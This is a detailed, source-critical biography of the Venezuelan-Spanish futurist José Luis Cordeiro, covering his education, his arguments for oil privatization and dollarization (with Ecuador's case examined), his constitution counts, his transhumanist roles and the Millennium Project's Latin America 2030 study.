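# José Luis Cordeiro: engineer, economist and futurist

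## Who is José Luis Cordeiro, and how did he begin as an engineer?

José Luis Cordeiro Mateo (born in Caracas on 1 April 1962) is a Venezuelan-Spanish engineer, writer and futurist. In the 1990s he wrote about Latin American economies and argued for dollarization, the replacement of a country's own currency by the US dollar. He later became one of the best-known Spanish-speaking advocates of radical life extension, and he now works from Madrid. His most quoted forecast is that death will be "optional" by 2045. He set it out in *La muerte de la muerte* ("The Death of Death"), a 2018 book with the British futurist David Wood, and campaigned on it in the 2019 European Parliament election as the head of a small party for Latin Americans in Europe. During that campaign, Rodríguez noted in *Este venezolano lleva la inmortalidad a la campaña electoral europea*, an interview for the newspaper ALnavío,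 that scientists had heavily criticized the forecast and that some people called Cordeiro a charlatan.

Cordeiro describes himself as an engineer, economist, futurist, visionary, transhumanist, singularitarian and immortalist, according to *Jose Luis Cordeiro, Ex Officio*, a profile on The Millennium Project's website. The Millennium Project is an international futures-research network, and he sits on its board. A futurist practises futures studies, or foresight, the systematic study of possible futures by methods such as expert surveys and scenarios. Most people in the field lay out several futures and ask what might lead to each. Cordeiro has done this too, but the public knows him for predicting a single outcome and giving a date for it.

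Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Someone can hold this view and still doubt that the technology will arrive soon. An immortalist, in Cordeiro's usage, goes further and believes that medicine can and should end death from ageing. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. According to the blurb for one of his talks, in the speaker agency HiCue Speakers' *José Luis Cordeiro*, some humans might become "transhumans and posthumans" once machines have overtaken people.

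### Origins and sources

Cordeiro's Spanish parents emigrated from Madrid to Venezuela during the Franco dictatorship, according to his personal website. Most published information about his early life also comes from him.

The fullest account is the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. José Luis Cordeiro, MBA*, an advisory-board profile from an American non-profit concerned with technological catastrophe. It reads as though Cordeiro supplied the text himself. It opens by calling him a citizen of "our small planet in a big unknown universe" and mentions that he donates his book royalties. HiCue Speakers uses nearly the same text, with "Mr. Cordeiro" in place of "José", and long passages also appear in Singularity Weblog's *Jose Cordeiro on Longevity and Cryonics Summit*. All three use the same slightly odd English to describe his thesis, which "consisted of a dynamic modeling" for a space station.

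The three biographies therefore count as one source. Their publishers also have their own interests, since the foundation's profile lists him as one of its directors and the agency sells his talks. The account may still be true, but agreement among the biographies doesn't make it more credible. A claim becomes more credible only when a school, an employer or a research institute confirms it from its own records. For Cordeiro's education and first jobs, such confirmation has come from two places, one in France and one in Japan.

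### MIT

According to the shared biographical notes, Cordeiro took a bachelor's and a master's degree in mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a minor in economics and languages. His thesis was the dynamic model for Freedom, the space station NASA was then planning. The notes give no title, supervisor or year for the thesis. President Reagan ordered NASA to build a station in January 1984, the project was named Freedom in 1988, and Cordeiro finished his next degree in 1991. If the notes are right, he wrote the thesis between 1984 and 1991. They also equate Freedom with today's International Space Station, which is a simplification, since NASA never built Freedom as designed. NASA reworked the plan in 1993 and brought in Russia, and the first module of the new station was launched in 1998.

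A dynamic model is a set of equations for how a structure moves when forces act on it. Engineers divide the structure into parts, assign each part a mass, a stiffness and a damping (how fast its vibrations die away), and calculate the motion that follows from a given push. These models are especially important for space stations, whose trusses and solar panels are so long, light and flexible that a docking spacecraft or a firing thruster sets them swinging. The swinging disturbs the direction the station points, and a badly tuned control system can increase it by pushing at the wrong moment. Nobody can test the assembled station on the ground, so the designers depend on the model. It is not clear from the notes which part of the problem Cordeiro worked on.

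No biography comes with confirmation from MIT, so the only direct evidence for the two degrees is his own account. There are reasons to believe him. He has told the same story for years, and in 2019 he told Rodríguez flatly that he was an engineer from MIT. Hostile journalists have covered him and could easily have checked his degrees. He also went on to a graduate business school that would normally have asked for proof of a first degree. The notes add lifetime membership of Tau Beta Pi, the American honour society for engineering students, and Sigma Xi, the honour society for researchers. Both memberships would fit a strong student, but neither is separately confirmed. MIT's libraries catalogue the institute's theses, and an entry there would confirm the title and year of his.

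Cordeiro's role at MIT after he graduated is less clear. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, he "has lectured as an Invited Professor" at several institutions, including MIT. The title looks like a literal translation of the Spanish *profesor invitado*, which can cover anything from a term's teaching to a guest lecture, and the notes include no department, course or date. In *José Luis Cordeiro, PhD*, his speaker page for the longevity conference Life Summit Berlin, the claim is simply that he "has taught at MIT". The Russian broadcaster RT went furthest, titling a September 2017 video with a prediction that everyone would be immortal in thirty years and attributing it to an MIT scientist.

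Nothing supports that last description. Even the notes, which are not modest, list no research post at MIT. By his own account he studied there, and the claim that he taught there may refer to a single invited talk. The difference matters because he makes medical forecasts. A viewer who hears "MIT scientist" will probably imagine a laboratory working on ageing, but his MIT degrees are in mechanical engineering.

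Descriptions of a later post have become inflated in the same way. The Lifeboat Foundation profile calls Cordeiro a teaching fellow of Singularity University, a Californian training organisation, and HiCue Speakers calls him "founding faculty". *José Luis Cordeiro*, a later page from another agency, Thinking Heads, lists him as one of the university's founders.

### Georgetown, INSEAD and the doctorate

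After MIT, according to the notes, Cordeiro studied international economics and comparative politics at Georgetown University in Washington. The notes use "earned" for his MIT degrees but only "studied" for Georgetown, and they mention no degree from there. His claim to be an economist therefore rests on his MIT minor, the Georgetown courses, a business degree with a concentration in finance and, above all, his later publications.

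As a student he also worked with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in Vienna, which helps poorer countries build up industry, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign-policy institute in Washington. CSIS was part of Georgetown University until 1987, so a placement there would have been a natural step for a Georgetown student. None of these accounts includes confirmation from either organisation, and it is not clear what he did or for how long.

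The business degree is the first item with independent support. INSEAD, the business school at Fontainebleau near Paris, interviewed him for its alumni podcast and stated that he graduated from its MBA programme in 1991. The school is a good source on its own graduates but a weaker one on the rest of his career, for which the podcast's introduction gives the usual list of posts. According to the notes, he majored in finance and globalization.

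The doctorate is the least clear part of his education. According to the notes, he started it at MIT, continued it in Tokyo and earned it at Universidad Simón Bolívar, a public university in Caracas known for science and engineering. The notes don't include its subject, title or year. The Millennium Project says only that he "graduated in science" at that university, which a reader could easily take to mean a first degree.

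Cordeiro's time in Japan, at least, is documented. The title page of his July 2008 discussion paper, *Constitutions around the World*, lists him as a Visiting Research Fellow of the Institute of Developing Economies. The institute, in Chiba, outside Tokyo, is a semi-governmental body that studies developing countries and has been part of Japan's trade organisation, JETRO, since 1998. Its *VRF Series* of reports by visiting fellows includes his "Telephones and Economic Growth", number 441, dated December 2008. These records show that he held the fellowship and produced research during it, but a fellowship at a research institute does not show that he was enrolled anywhere as a doctoral student.

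The telephone study, published as a book in 2010, compares the growth of telephone networks with the growth of national output in 41 countries from 1900 to 2000. The two rise together very closely. Cordeiro then tried to find out which came first, using a Granger causality test. This checks whether past values of one series (telephones, say) improve a forecast of another (output) beyond what the second series' own past provides. He found no general pattern, since telephones helped to predict growth in some countries but not in others. The study is competent, conventional academic work, and much more cautious than his later forecasts.

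The telephone study may also have been his doctoral research, but no source connects the two. The 2008 discussion paper doesn't mention a doctorate among his affiliations, though he thanks Klaus Jaffe, a scholar at Universidad Simón Bolívar in Caracas, for comments. The author's note to the 2010 book lists MIT, Georgetown and INSEAD but neither the doctorate nor that university. These omissions would fit a degree awarded around 2010 or later, after his stay in Japan, but author's notes omit things for many reasons. Without the thesis, its subject is a guess, and the evidence for the doctorate itself comes from other author's notes.

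### Schlumberger, oil and consulting

By his own account, Cordeiro's first job after graduating was as a petroleum exploration engineer for Schlumberger, a French-founded company that sells technical services to oil producers. It is unclear from the notes whether he had graduated from MIT or INSEAD, so the job could date from the 1980s or the early 1990s.

Exploration engineers help find out whether a piece of ground holds oil or gas worth extracting. Geologists and geophysicists first pick a promising spot, usually by sending sound waves into the earth and mapping the echoes from layers of rock. The oil company then drills a test well. Engineers from a firm like Schlumberger lower instruments down the hole on a cable and record the properties of the rock metre by metre, which is called well logging. The Schlumberger brothers built their company in the 1920s on one such measurement, electrical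 resistivity.

Salt water conducts electricity and oil does not, so porous rock full of oil resists a current more than the same rock full of water. Suppose a sandstone would measure 2.5 ohm-metres if water filled all its pores, but the measured value is 40, which is sixteen times as high. In a common form of Archie's law, a rule that engineers use, the share of the pore space filled by water is one divided by the square root of that ratio. Water therefore fills about a quarter of the pore space, and oil or gas probably fills the rest. The client uses such figures to decide whether to spend much more money on the well or plug it. If Cordeiro had the usual job of a young engineer at Schlumberger, he would have spent his days on this kind of work, often in remote places.

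In the notes, Cordeiro next appears as an adviser "for several years" to many of the world's large oil companies, including Agip, BP, ChevronTexaco, ExxonMobil, PDVSA, Pemex, Petrobras, Repsol, Shell and Total. PDVSA, Pemex and Petrobras were the state-controlled companies of Venezuela, Mexico and Brazil. The list is impressive but hard to assess, because it gives no project, date or contact at any of the ten. Advising could have meant running a year-long study or speaking for an afternoon at a staff meeting. ChevronTexaco had that name only from 2001 to 2005, so Cordeiro probably drew up the list in those years, and later biographies have copied it.

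The last of his early jobs was in Paris, at the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, where he specialised in strategy, finance and restructuring (reorganising companies in difficulty). The sequence is plausible, as INSEAD is close to Paris and consulting firms recruit many of its graduates. But the phrase used in the notes, "initiating his relation" with the firm, could describe either an employee or an outside contractor.

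He also reports that he took part in the transformation and privatization of several Latin American oil companies, though he names none of them. Governments in the region sold oil assets in the 1990s, with Argentina's YPF the largest case, and a consultant with his training could well have worked on such sales. He came away from the work he describes with firm opinions about who should own oil, and in 1998 he published a book on the subject in Venezuela, where the state owned nearly all of it.

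## What did he argue about Latin American economies?

Cordeiro wrote most of his economic books between the mid-1990s and 2000. In them he argued that Latin American governments had taken control of things they managed badly, above all oil and money, and that ordinary people had suffered as a result. McGraw-Hill published the first, *El desafío latinoamericano* ("The Latin American Challenge"), and brought out another edition in 2007 with a subtitle about "five great challenges". According to the Lifeboat Foundation profile, it was a continental bestseller and more than 100 universities use it, though the profile doesn't name any of them.

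In *La segunda muerte de Bolívar… y el renacer de Venezuela* (2018), a new edition of his 1998 book on Venezuela's currency, Cordeiro recalls his travels for *El desafío*. In almost every country, people asked how a Venezuelan could write about Latin America when Venezuela was doing worst. He responded with three books, on Venezuela's oil, money and education, which he says develop the ideas in *El desafío*. In the education book, *Benesuela vs. Venezuela* (the first word is deliberately misspelled), he argued that no country progresses for long without educating its people.

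He wrote as a classical liberal, favouring a small state, private property and free markets. From 1996 he wrote a fortnightly column for *El Universal*, a large Venezuelan newspaper. He also sat on the academic committee of CEDICE, the free-market institute in Caracas that published the currency book. By his own account he taught Venezuela's first formal course on the Austrian School of economics. The school's best-known member, Friedrich Hayek, wanted to end the state's monopoly on money.

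### Who should own the oil

Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976 and put it under a state company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA). In *The Great Taboo* (1998) Cordeiro proposed to reverse this by making Venezuelans themselves the owners, rather than simply selling the company to the highest bidder. The book's Spanish subtitle calls for the "democratization" of oil as well as its removal from state hands. In the acknowledgements to the currency book, he thanks the "future" PDVSA, which he renames *Petróleos de los "Venezolanos"*, the Venezuelans' oil company.

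He wanted to cure a problem that was political as much as economic. Unlike most governments, Venezuela's lived on oil rather than taxes, so it could spend badly for years without having to keep taxpayers reasonably content, while citizens and businesses competed for its favours. The novelist and politician Arturo Uslar Pietri also argued in his preface to the currency book that the nation lived off the state's oil income. If citizens received the oil profits instead, the government would have to tax them to pay for schools and police, and they would have a reason to watch how it spent the money.

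As evidence, Cordeiro contrasted the years from 1914 to 1975, when living standards rose and poverty fell, with the two decades after nationalisation. By 1998, he wrote, poverty had reached 80% of the population and real incomes had fallen back to their 1952 level. The timing fits both his argument and changes in the oil price, which soared in the 1970s and collapsed in 1986. Norway has grown rich while its government has kept a majority stake in the country's largest oil company. The results of state ownership may depend on how well a government is held to account before the oil money arrives.

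In his 1998 introduction, he doesn't specify how many shares each citizen would get or whether they could sell them. If they could, poor families might sell quickly at low prices, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s, and a few investors would end up owning the company. Without the right to sell, the shares would have no market price, and their millions of owners would have little control over the managers.

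The main objection is that oil is a strategic national asset that the state should keep. According to ALnavío's *La dura crítica de Rafael Quiroz a la propuesta de María Corina*, the economist Rafael Quiroz called a later plan by the opposition leader María Corina Machado to privatize the whole industry "antinational", and argued that PDVSA could be rebuilt with private investment without being sold. Cordeiro could reply that citizens are the nation, though that reply would weaken once they began selling their shares to foreigners. Quiroz also points to a legal obstacle, article 303 of the constitution, which reserves all of PDVSA's shares for the state. Venezuela adopted that constitution under Hugo Chávez in 1999, a year after Cordeiro's book, and Chávez later tightened the government's control of the company.

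### From a currency board to the dollar

The "second death" in Cordeiro's title is the collapse of Venezuela's currency, the bolívar, which is named after the independence leader Simón Bolívar. A dollar had once cost 3.30 bolívares, and by 1998 it cost more than 500. Cordeiro calculated that over twenty years the minimum wage had risen fiftyfold, from 1,500 to 75,000 bolívares, while prices had risen more than two hundredfold. By those figures, the minimum wage bought about a quarter of what it had at the start. He blamed a 1974 law that gave the government full ownership of the central bank, half of which had belonged to private shareholders. He argued that afterward nobody could stop politicians from printing money to cover their spending.

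As a remedy, he proposed a new currency in 1998, the *peso fuerte*, worth exactly one dollar and managed by a currency board. A currency board exchanges local money for dollars at a fixed rate and issues new notes only when it has the dollars to back them. The American economist Gary Becker, a Nobel laureate, explained in a foreword that a government under such a system can no longer print money to get out of trouble. Becker added that he was no expert on Venezuela.

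Becker and Cordeiro were thinking of Argentina, which had tied its peso to the dollar in 1991 and abandoned the link in early 2002. Its system had never been a strict currency board. *Ecuador, un país dolarizado* (de Ampuero, Andrade Rada and colleagues, 2021) explains that Argentine law allowed government bonds to replace up to 20% of the dollar backing, and 33% in exceptional circumstances. Borrowers paid about 25% interest on peso loans and 5% on dollar loans, which shows how much lenders feared a devaluation. Cordeiro blames the collapse on money without enough backing, though public debt, which grew from 34% of national output in 1991 to 52% in 2001, also played a part. By 2016 he was asking why anyone would want a currency equal to the dollar when they could have the dollar itself.

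Under dollarization, the central bank sets a final exchange rate and uses its dollar reserves to buy up the local notes. Banks convert accounts and loans at the same rate, and employers convert wages. From then on, the central bank has no currency to issue. New dollars reach the country through exports, foreign investment, loans and the money emigrants send home.

A country that dollarizes no longer risks devaluation, because it has no currency of its own to devalue. Savings keep their value against the dollar, and the government cannot print money to cover a deficit. Interest rates may also fall. Cordeiro notes that El Salvador held its colón steady for years before it dollarized in 2001, but rates on colón loans stayed high because people still feared a devaluation.

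In return, the country gives up its own monetary policy. If the price of its main export falls, it can't cut interest rates or let its currency drop to make other exports cheaper, so it has to adjust through lower wages or lost jobs. It also loses seigniorage, the income a state earns from issuing money. Cordeiro says Ecuador used about $800 million of its reserves to dollarize. At 5% interest, those reserves would have earned $40 million a year, while the dollar notes in circulation earn Ecuador nothing.

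The third loss matters most in a banking crisis. A central bank with its own currency can act as lender of last resort, creating money to lend to a sound bank when frightened depositors all want their savings at once. The central bank of a dollarized country can lend only dollars it already has or can borrow. De Ampuero and colleagues would rely instead on foreign banks, which can bring in funds from abroad, but this works only if their head offices are willing to send money into a country in trouble.

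### Ecuador's conversion

Ecuador dollarized during such a crisis. Primicias' *La dolarización cumple un cuarto de siglo en Ecuador* (2025) recounts that depositors found the banks shut on 8 March 1999, and that a closure announced for one day left many without their savings for months. The government rescued banks with newly printed sucres, and the currency collapsed. Ekos' *25 años de la dolarización en Ecuador* quotes the televised speech of 9 January 2000 in which President Jamil Mahuad announced that Ecuador would adopt the dollar at a rate of 25,000 sucres.

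In June 1999, when a dollar cost 12,000 sucres, a family with 10 million sucres in the bank had savings worth $833. Converted at 25,000 sucres to the dollar, they became $400. No later government could devalue those dollars, but the family had already lost more than half the value of its savings. Many savers lost up to 60%, according to LatinFinance (2002).

Prices then kept rising in dollars. The sucre had fallen so far that rents, wages and local services had become very cheap by international standards, and over the next two years they rose toward international levels. Inflation was 91% in 2000 and 23.5% in 2001, according to de Ampuero and colleagues. By the end of 2000, the family's $400 bought roughly what $209 had bought in January.

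De Ampuero and her co-author Pedro Romero support dollarization but call the chosen exchange rate a very costly mistake. The authorities feared running out of dollars, and a higher rate let them buy back more sucres with their reserves. At 25,000 sucres to the dollar, the $800 million Cordeiro mentions would buy back 20 trillion sucres, which would have cost about $1.7 billion at 12,000.

### Did his book bring it about?

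Cordeiro published *La segunda muerte de Sucre… y el renacer del Ecuador* ("The Second Death of Sucre") in 1999 with the Instituto Ecuatoriano de Economía Política (IEEP), a free-market institute in Guayaquil. Ecuador named its currency after Antonio José de Sucre, another hero of independence. In his 2016 introduction to the Venezuelan book, Cordeiro writes that Ecuadorians publicly recognise him as one of the "fathers" of dollarization and that the Ecuadorian book served as the basis for the process.

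The book came before the decision and could have influenced it, but the idea was already well established. Ecuadorians used dollars alongside sucres through the 1990s, as Chiriboga describes in *Una aproximación sociológica sobre dolarización y cultura en el Ecuador* (2019). President Abdalá Bucaram planned an Argentine-style currency link before he lost office in February 1997. Rómulo López Sabando, an Ecuadorian lawyer, had been arguing for dollarization for about twenty years, according to the author's note in his *La dolarización, el FMI y los intereses creados*.

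Ecuadorians most often credit Joyce de Ginatta, a businesswoman who led Guayaquil's chamber of small industry, for dollarization. LatinFinance dates her campaign to 1997 and describes the debates she organised in late 1998, titled "Convertibility, Dollarization, or What?". Primicias' obituary, *¿Quién fue Joyce de Ginatta, impulsora de la dolarización en Ecuador?*, covers her chamber's pressure on the government from 1998 and a protest march of 50,000 people in 1999. Neither article mentions Cordeiro.

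Others give less credit to any campaigner. The economist de la Torre Muñoz (2011), in *Mitos y lecciones de la dolarización*, attributes the change to an exceptionally hard economic situation and a favourable political moment. López Sabando, who had wanted dollarization for decades, called it an abrupt and desperate decision by a president who never believed in it. One economist close to the government told LatinFinance that Mahuad had been about to resign when political and business leaders offered to support him if he adopted the dollar. Indigenous groups and army officers still overthrew him twelve days later, but his successor, Gustavo Noboa, kept the policy.

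Cordeiro is not among the insiders who contributed to Mahuad's own book on these events. Primicias' *Jamil Mahuad cuenta su versión sobre el feriado bancario y la dolarización* lists a former finance minister, central bank officials and the Venezuelan economist Ricardo Hausmann, among others. Cordeiro's own publisher, the IEEP, co-published de Ampuero and colleagues, whose introduction credits the institute with winning "the battle of ideas" but does not name him either. In CPSI's *Why Dollarization Works in Ecuador*, an economist who worked at the institute recalls that he and his colleague Franklin López were looking for answers to the banking crisis themselves.

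Cordeiro describes the Sucre book as similar to his Venezuelan one, which he says was mainly about fixed exchange rates and currency boards. If the two were that alike, Ecuador's dollarization went further than his book recommended. Accounts that rank him among the thinkers behind dollarization usually cite an article in the Ecuadorian magazine *Vistazo* on who promoted it. He quite likely campaigned for dollarization, and being named in such an article would support that, but it would not show that the government worked from his book.

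He also says he took part in El Salvador's dollarization and in Montenegro's and Kosovo's adoption of the German mark and later the euro. He does not name a post or employer for any of this work.

### How dollarization has fared

Cordeiro was right about inflation. Romero and Sandoval (2019), in *La dolarización no requiere de un Banco Central activo*, describe the years since 2000 as Ecuador's longest period of low inflation, and in 2018 prices fell slightly. He was also right that dollarization would be popular. According to Primicias, by January 2025 it had survived eight governments, including left-wing ones that disliked it. The following month, the movement of former president Rafael Correa, a longstanding critic of dollarization, gave priority in the National Assembly to an amendment that would make the dollar the official currency (Primicias, *Los correístas, críticos feroces de la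 dolarización, ahora hablan de protegerla*, 2025).

His wider claims are harder to accept. Cordeiro credits dollarization with raising Ecuador's minimum wage from $40 in 2000 to $366 about fifteen years later. But $40 was the wage at the bottom of the crisis, after the sucre had collapsed, and prices more than doubled in the first two years. High oil prices and money from emigrants also helped Ecuador in the following decade. Peru and Colombia brought inflation down to single figures in the same period while keeping their own currencies.

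The dollar also didn't force governments to balance their budgets, which many supporters had hoped it would. Ecuador defaulted on part of its foreign debt in 2008 and had to renegotiate its bonds again in 2020. The economist and former vice-president Alberto Dahik mocks the reverence for the policy in the title of his *25 años de la idola-rización*, a pun on "idol". The economy grew by 3.7% in 2025, and output per person is now about $7,600 a year, still modest for the region.

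Cordeiro kept arguing for dollarization elsewhere. He wrote *¿Pesos o dólares?* about Mexico and later a book on the financial crisis with the Spanish economist Ramón Tamames, which London Speaker Bureau's *Jose Luis Cordeiro* lists among his recent work. The case for dollarization in Venezuela became personal when his father died of kidney failure in Caracas, and Cordeiro blamed the lack of medical supplies on the shortage of dollars. He also recalls that Robert Mundell, a Nobel laureate he had invited to Venezuela in 2001, predicted that the world would probably have only about five currencies by 2030, though in 2026 it still has well over a hundred.

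### Counting constitutions

In August 1998, when Chávez was campaigning for president on the promise of a new constitution, *The New York Times* quoted Cordeiro on how often Latin American countries replaced theirs. He said constitutions had become like shirts that rulers "put on and take off at their whim". Ten years later, during his fellowship at the Institute of Developing Economies in Japan, he set out the figures on these replacements in *Constitutions around the World*, which he expanded into a book in 2009.

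Cordeiro counted how many constitutions each country had adopted and how many articles its current one contained. The Dominican Republic had adopted the most, 32, followed by Venezuela with 26, Haiti with 24 and Ecuador with 20. His table gives an average of about twelve for Latin America and four for Europe. The United States has had one, with seven articles, while Ecuador's 2008 constitution has 444. He concluded that frequent replacement is almost always a sign of political instability, but that one can infer little from a low number, since a lasting dictatorship may also keep the same constitution for decades.

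The totals depend on what counts as a new constitution. Cordeiro acknowledges that historians' counts for Peru range from nine to eighteen. Older countries have also had more time to adopt new constitutions. Chad adopted nine between 1960 and 1996, or one every four years, a slightly faster pace than the Dominican Republic's.

A more serious mistake affects his conclusion. He contrasts the Dominican Republic with Puerto Rico, which he says is the wealthiest economy in Latin America and has had only two constitutions "since it became independent". Puerto Rico is a territory of the United States and has never been independent. It is subject to the American constitution as well as its own, so it isn't evidence of what a short constitution does for a Latin American state. The institute's page for Cordeiro's paper carries a general warning that most discussion papers are unedited and may contain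 errors.

PanAm Post's *Wiki Constitutionalism* (2013) nevertheless used Cordeiro's count of constitutions to argue that Latin America has the world's most tortuous constitutional history. It gives the number of countries with twenty or more constitutions as five, but Cordeiro's table has four.

His other comparative study, on telephones and economic growth, has held up better. Cordeiro found that mobile phones and the internet had not spread in the same pattern as the telegraph and the fixed telephone. He noted that mobile phones were already replacing landlines.

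## How did he become a futurist, and what posts has he held?

Cordeiro was already moving toward futures studies while writing about oil and money. His 1998 book on education, *Benesuela vs. Venezuela*, contains scenarios for the country's future, according to *La Prospectiva en Iberoamérica* (Agreda, Aguirre et al., 2016), a survey of futures studies that Cordeiro edited. In 2000 he helped found a society of futurists in Caracas, and in 2005 he chaired an international transhumanist conference there.

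Cordeiro gives most of the credit for his becoming a futurist to Arturo Uslar Pietri, who had written the preface to his currency book. In the survey's chapter on Venezuela, which he wrote with the sociologist Freddy Blanco, Cordeiro calls Uslar Pietri his mentor and says they worked together for a decade. Uslar Pietri died in February 2001, so they probably met around the time Cordeiro finished business school. In 1936 Uslar Pietri had urged Venezuelans to "sow the oil", meaning that they should invest oil income in farms and industries that would outlast the oil. Largely because of that phrase, the chapter ranks him as the country's most important futurist of the 20th century.

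The oil industry may have influenced him too. Shell began writing scenarios in the late 1960s and became famous for anticipating the 1973 oil shock. PDVSA produced detailed scenarios of the world oil market until the end of the 1990s. Cordeiro says he advised both companies, but he does not say he worked on their scenarios.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation profile, which gives no date, he also created Venezuela's first formal courses in futures studies, at the Universidad Central de Venezuela in Caracas. His chapter with Blanco reviews university teaching in the field but does not mention these courses. It describes elective classes on the subject from the mid-1970s and courses that the national science council ran in the early 1990s. He may have taught the first course devoted wholly to futures studies, but he did not introduce the subject to Venezuelan universities.

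### Two clubs in Caracas

The World Future Society is an American membership organisation for people interested in the future, founded in Washington in 1966. Cordeiro, Uslar Pietri and a group of professionals set up its Venezuelan chapter, the Sociedad Mundial del Futuro Venezuela, in 2000. Cordeiro led the chapter and is now its president emeritus. One speaker agency's page incorrectly lists him as the founder of the World Future Society itself, which was founded when he was four.

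The chapter ran courses, workshops and forums. Robert Mundell visited in 2001 for its first annual event. After Uslar Pietri's death, it created a yearly student prize, "Sembrar el Futuro" ("Sow the Future"), and sent the winners to the World Future Society's meetings abroad. Agreda and colleagues report that thousands of students have entered, but Cordeiro co-wrote the book chapter that gives this figure.

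He was also a director of the Venezuelan chapter of the Club of Rome, which people can join only by invitation. The Club is best known for commissioning *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which MIT researchers used a computer model to argue that population and industry could not keep growing on a finite planet. It called the world's connected problems the "world problematique". Cordeiro was an unlikely member. HiCue Speakers notes that he promoted classical liberal ideas there and spoke of a "World Opportunitique" instead. The dates of his directorship are unclear, but it had ended by 2016.

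### The transhumanists and TransVision 2005

Cordeiro's biographies also list him as a former director of two transhumanist organisations, the Extropy Institute and the World Transhumanist Association. A director of such an organisation is usually a board member rather than its head. The philosopher Max More and others built up the Extropy Institute in California in the early 1990s. Its early members hoped for longer lives and greater intelligence and believed strongly in free markets, which would have suited a classical liberal like Cordeiro. The institute closed in 2006, so he must have served before then.

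The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to give the transhumanist movement a broader political base and more academic weight. The association held a yearly conference called TransVision. BME's *TransVision 2004 Coverage PART ONE*, a report on the Toronto meeting, identifies Cordeiro in the group photograph as the host of the upcoming meeting in Caracas.

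Fight Aging!'s *Reminder, TransVision 2005 Registration* (2005) contains his invitation to the conference. Writing in March as conference chair, he announced participants from 21 countries and called the event the first international transhumanist conference in the developing world. Earlier TransVisions had all met in Europe or North America. Much of the letter promotes the trip, describing beaches, the world's highest waterfall and double rooms at $30 a night in a hotel built by Nelson Rockefeller. He also predicted the largest international gathering of transhumanists in history, but no attendance figure is available to confirm this.

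The conference took place on 22–24 July 2005. *Transhumanism and Bioethics* (2015), an entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, records these dates and an invited closing keynote. The conference is among the best documented of Cordeiro's activities in Venezuela.

Cordeiro probably had no doctorate in March 2005. He signed the letter as "M.S.", the usual abbreviation for a master's degree, while the international organiser, James Hughes, signed as "Ph.D." This fits the later date that Cordeiro's author's notes suggest for his doctorate.

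The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. Cordeiro's profile at The Millennium Project lists him as vice chair of Humanity+. The profile is undated, but it mentions his 2018 book and still names him as executive director of a network he stopped leading in 2024. This suggests that he was vice chair at some point after 2018, but it is unclear whether he still is.

### How the Millennium Project works

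Cordeiro's longest-running post is with the Millennium Project, which began in 1996 and publishes the *State of the Future* reports. Its sponsors have included the World Bank, the Rockefeller Foundation, Shell, General Motors and an environmental institute of the US Army. The small central office in Washington relies on nodes, which are groups of people and institutions in each country or region. A node finds local experts to answer the project's questionnaires, translates material, and passes the results to governments, universities and the press. The project had 40 nodes in June 2012, according to slides by Cordeiro (2012), and has more than 70 today.

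He chairs the Venezuelan node of The Millennium Project, which circulates guides to forecasting methods and publishes the *State of the Future*, and through it he has coordinated regional studies. He has kept the post since moving to Spain, and the project still gave him the title in February 2025. By then much of the work was representing the project abroad. In November 2024 he presented its reports at a government-backed forum in Moscow, where he also promoted the Russian edition of his book on ending death (The Millennium Project, *José Cordeiro joined “Inventing the Future” in Russia*, 2024).

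### Latin America 2030

His main work for the project, between 2009 and 2011, was a study of how Latin America might look in 2030. It started with a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give forecasts, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Delphi studies traditionally proceed in rounds, but this one was a "real-time" Delphi, run on a website where participants could see the current averages and change their answers at any time.

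Participants came from 59 countries. Fundación Botín's *Escenarios de América Latina 2030* (2012), a set of slides on the results, gives each leading country's share of the answers but no total. The smallest total that produces all ten listed percentages is 817, which would mean 117 answers from Brazil (14.32%), 92 from Argentina (11.26%) and 64 from Venezuela (7.83%).

That is a large number for a Delphi, but the participants were not a representative sample. Peru supplied slightly more answers than Mexico, which has about four times as many people. The nodes recruited the participants, so the averages partly reflect which nodes worked hardest.

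The participants estimated how likely each development was by 2030 and rated its importance out of ten. The organisers called important developments with a likelihood above 60% "good bets", and important ones below 50% "surprises". Some of the forecasts can already be compared with events, though 2030 is still four years away.

| Development by 2030 | Average likelihood | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
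| 90% of people over 11 use the internet | 74.3% | About three-quarters of people of all ages were online in 2025 |
| Tourism reaches five times its 2010 level | 64.9% | Visitors to Mexico, the region's main destination, had roughly doubled by 2024 |
| Most Latin American countries unite on the EU model | 47.7% | Half the members of the South American union UNASUR suspended their participation in 2018 |
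| Countries retreat from globalization and put up barriers | 37.5% | The United States raised tariffs sharply in 2025 |
| A pandemic kills more than 100 million people | 36.4% | Covid-19 killed about 15 million in its first two years |
| Most Latin American countries abolish their armies | 23.9% | No country in the region has done so in the 2020s |

The internet forecast may prove close to correct. The tourism forecast will almost certainly be wrong. It required growth of more than 8% a year for two decades, and it is hard to see why so many experts believed it. The experts were more realistic about political union, which Latin American leaders often promise, and about armies.

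### Four futures for the region

The nodes then wrote four scenarios, which describe possible but not necessarily likely futures. The scenarios differ in whether technology and the economy go well or badly, and whether society and politics do. Earlier material from the study called the best case "God is Latin American" and the worst "Disintegration in Hell". The Millennium Project's *Latin America 2030 Scenarios* (2012) uses calmer titles, but its first scenario still repeats President Lula's joke that God is Brazilian.

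Cordeiro wrote that scenario, "'Mañana' is Today", as a speech given in June 2030 by Javier Bolívar, the fictional chairman of a Latin American and Caribbean Union. In it, Chile became a developed country by the early 2020s and others followed. The region has a common currency, a respected university in Panama and open borders, and most countries have turned their armies into disaster-relief forces. A technological singularity is expected in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

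In the second scenario, two academics debate whether new technology has helped ordinary people or mainly enriched large companies. The third is a "secret" report on a region in which drug cartels control governments and half of young people work for organised crime. In the fourth, advanced computer networks bring growth to countries whose politics are breaking down, until the networks fail.

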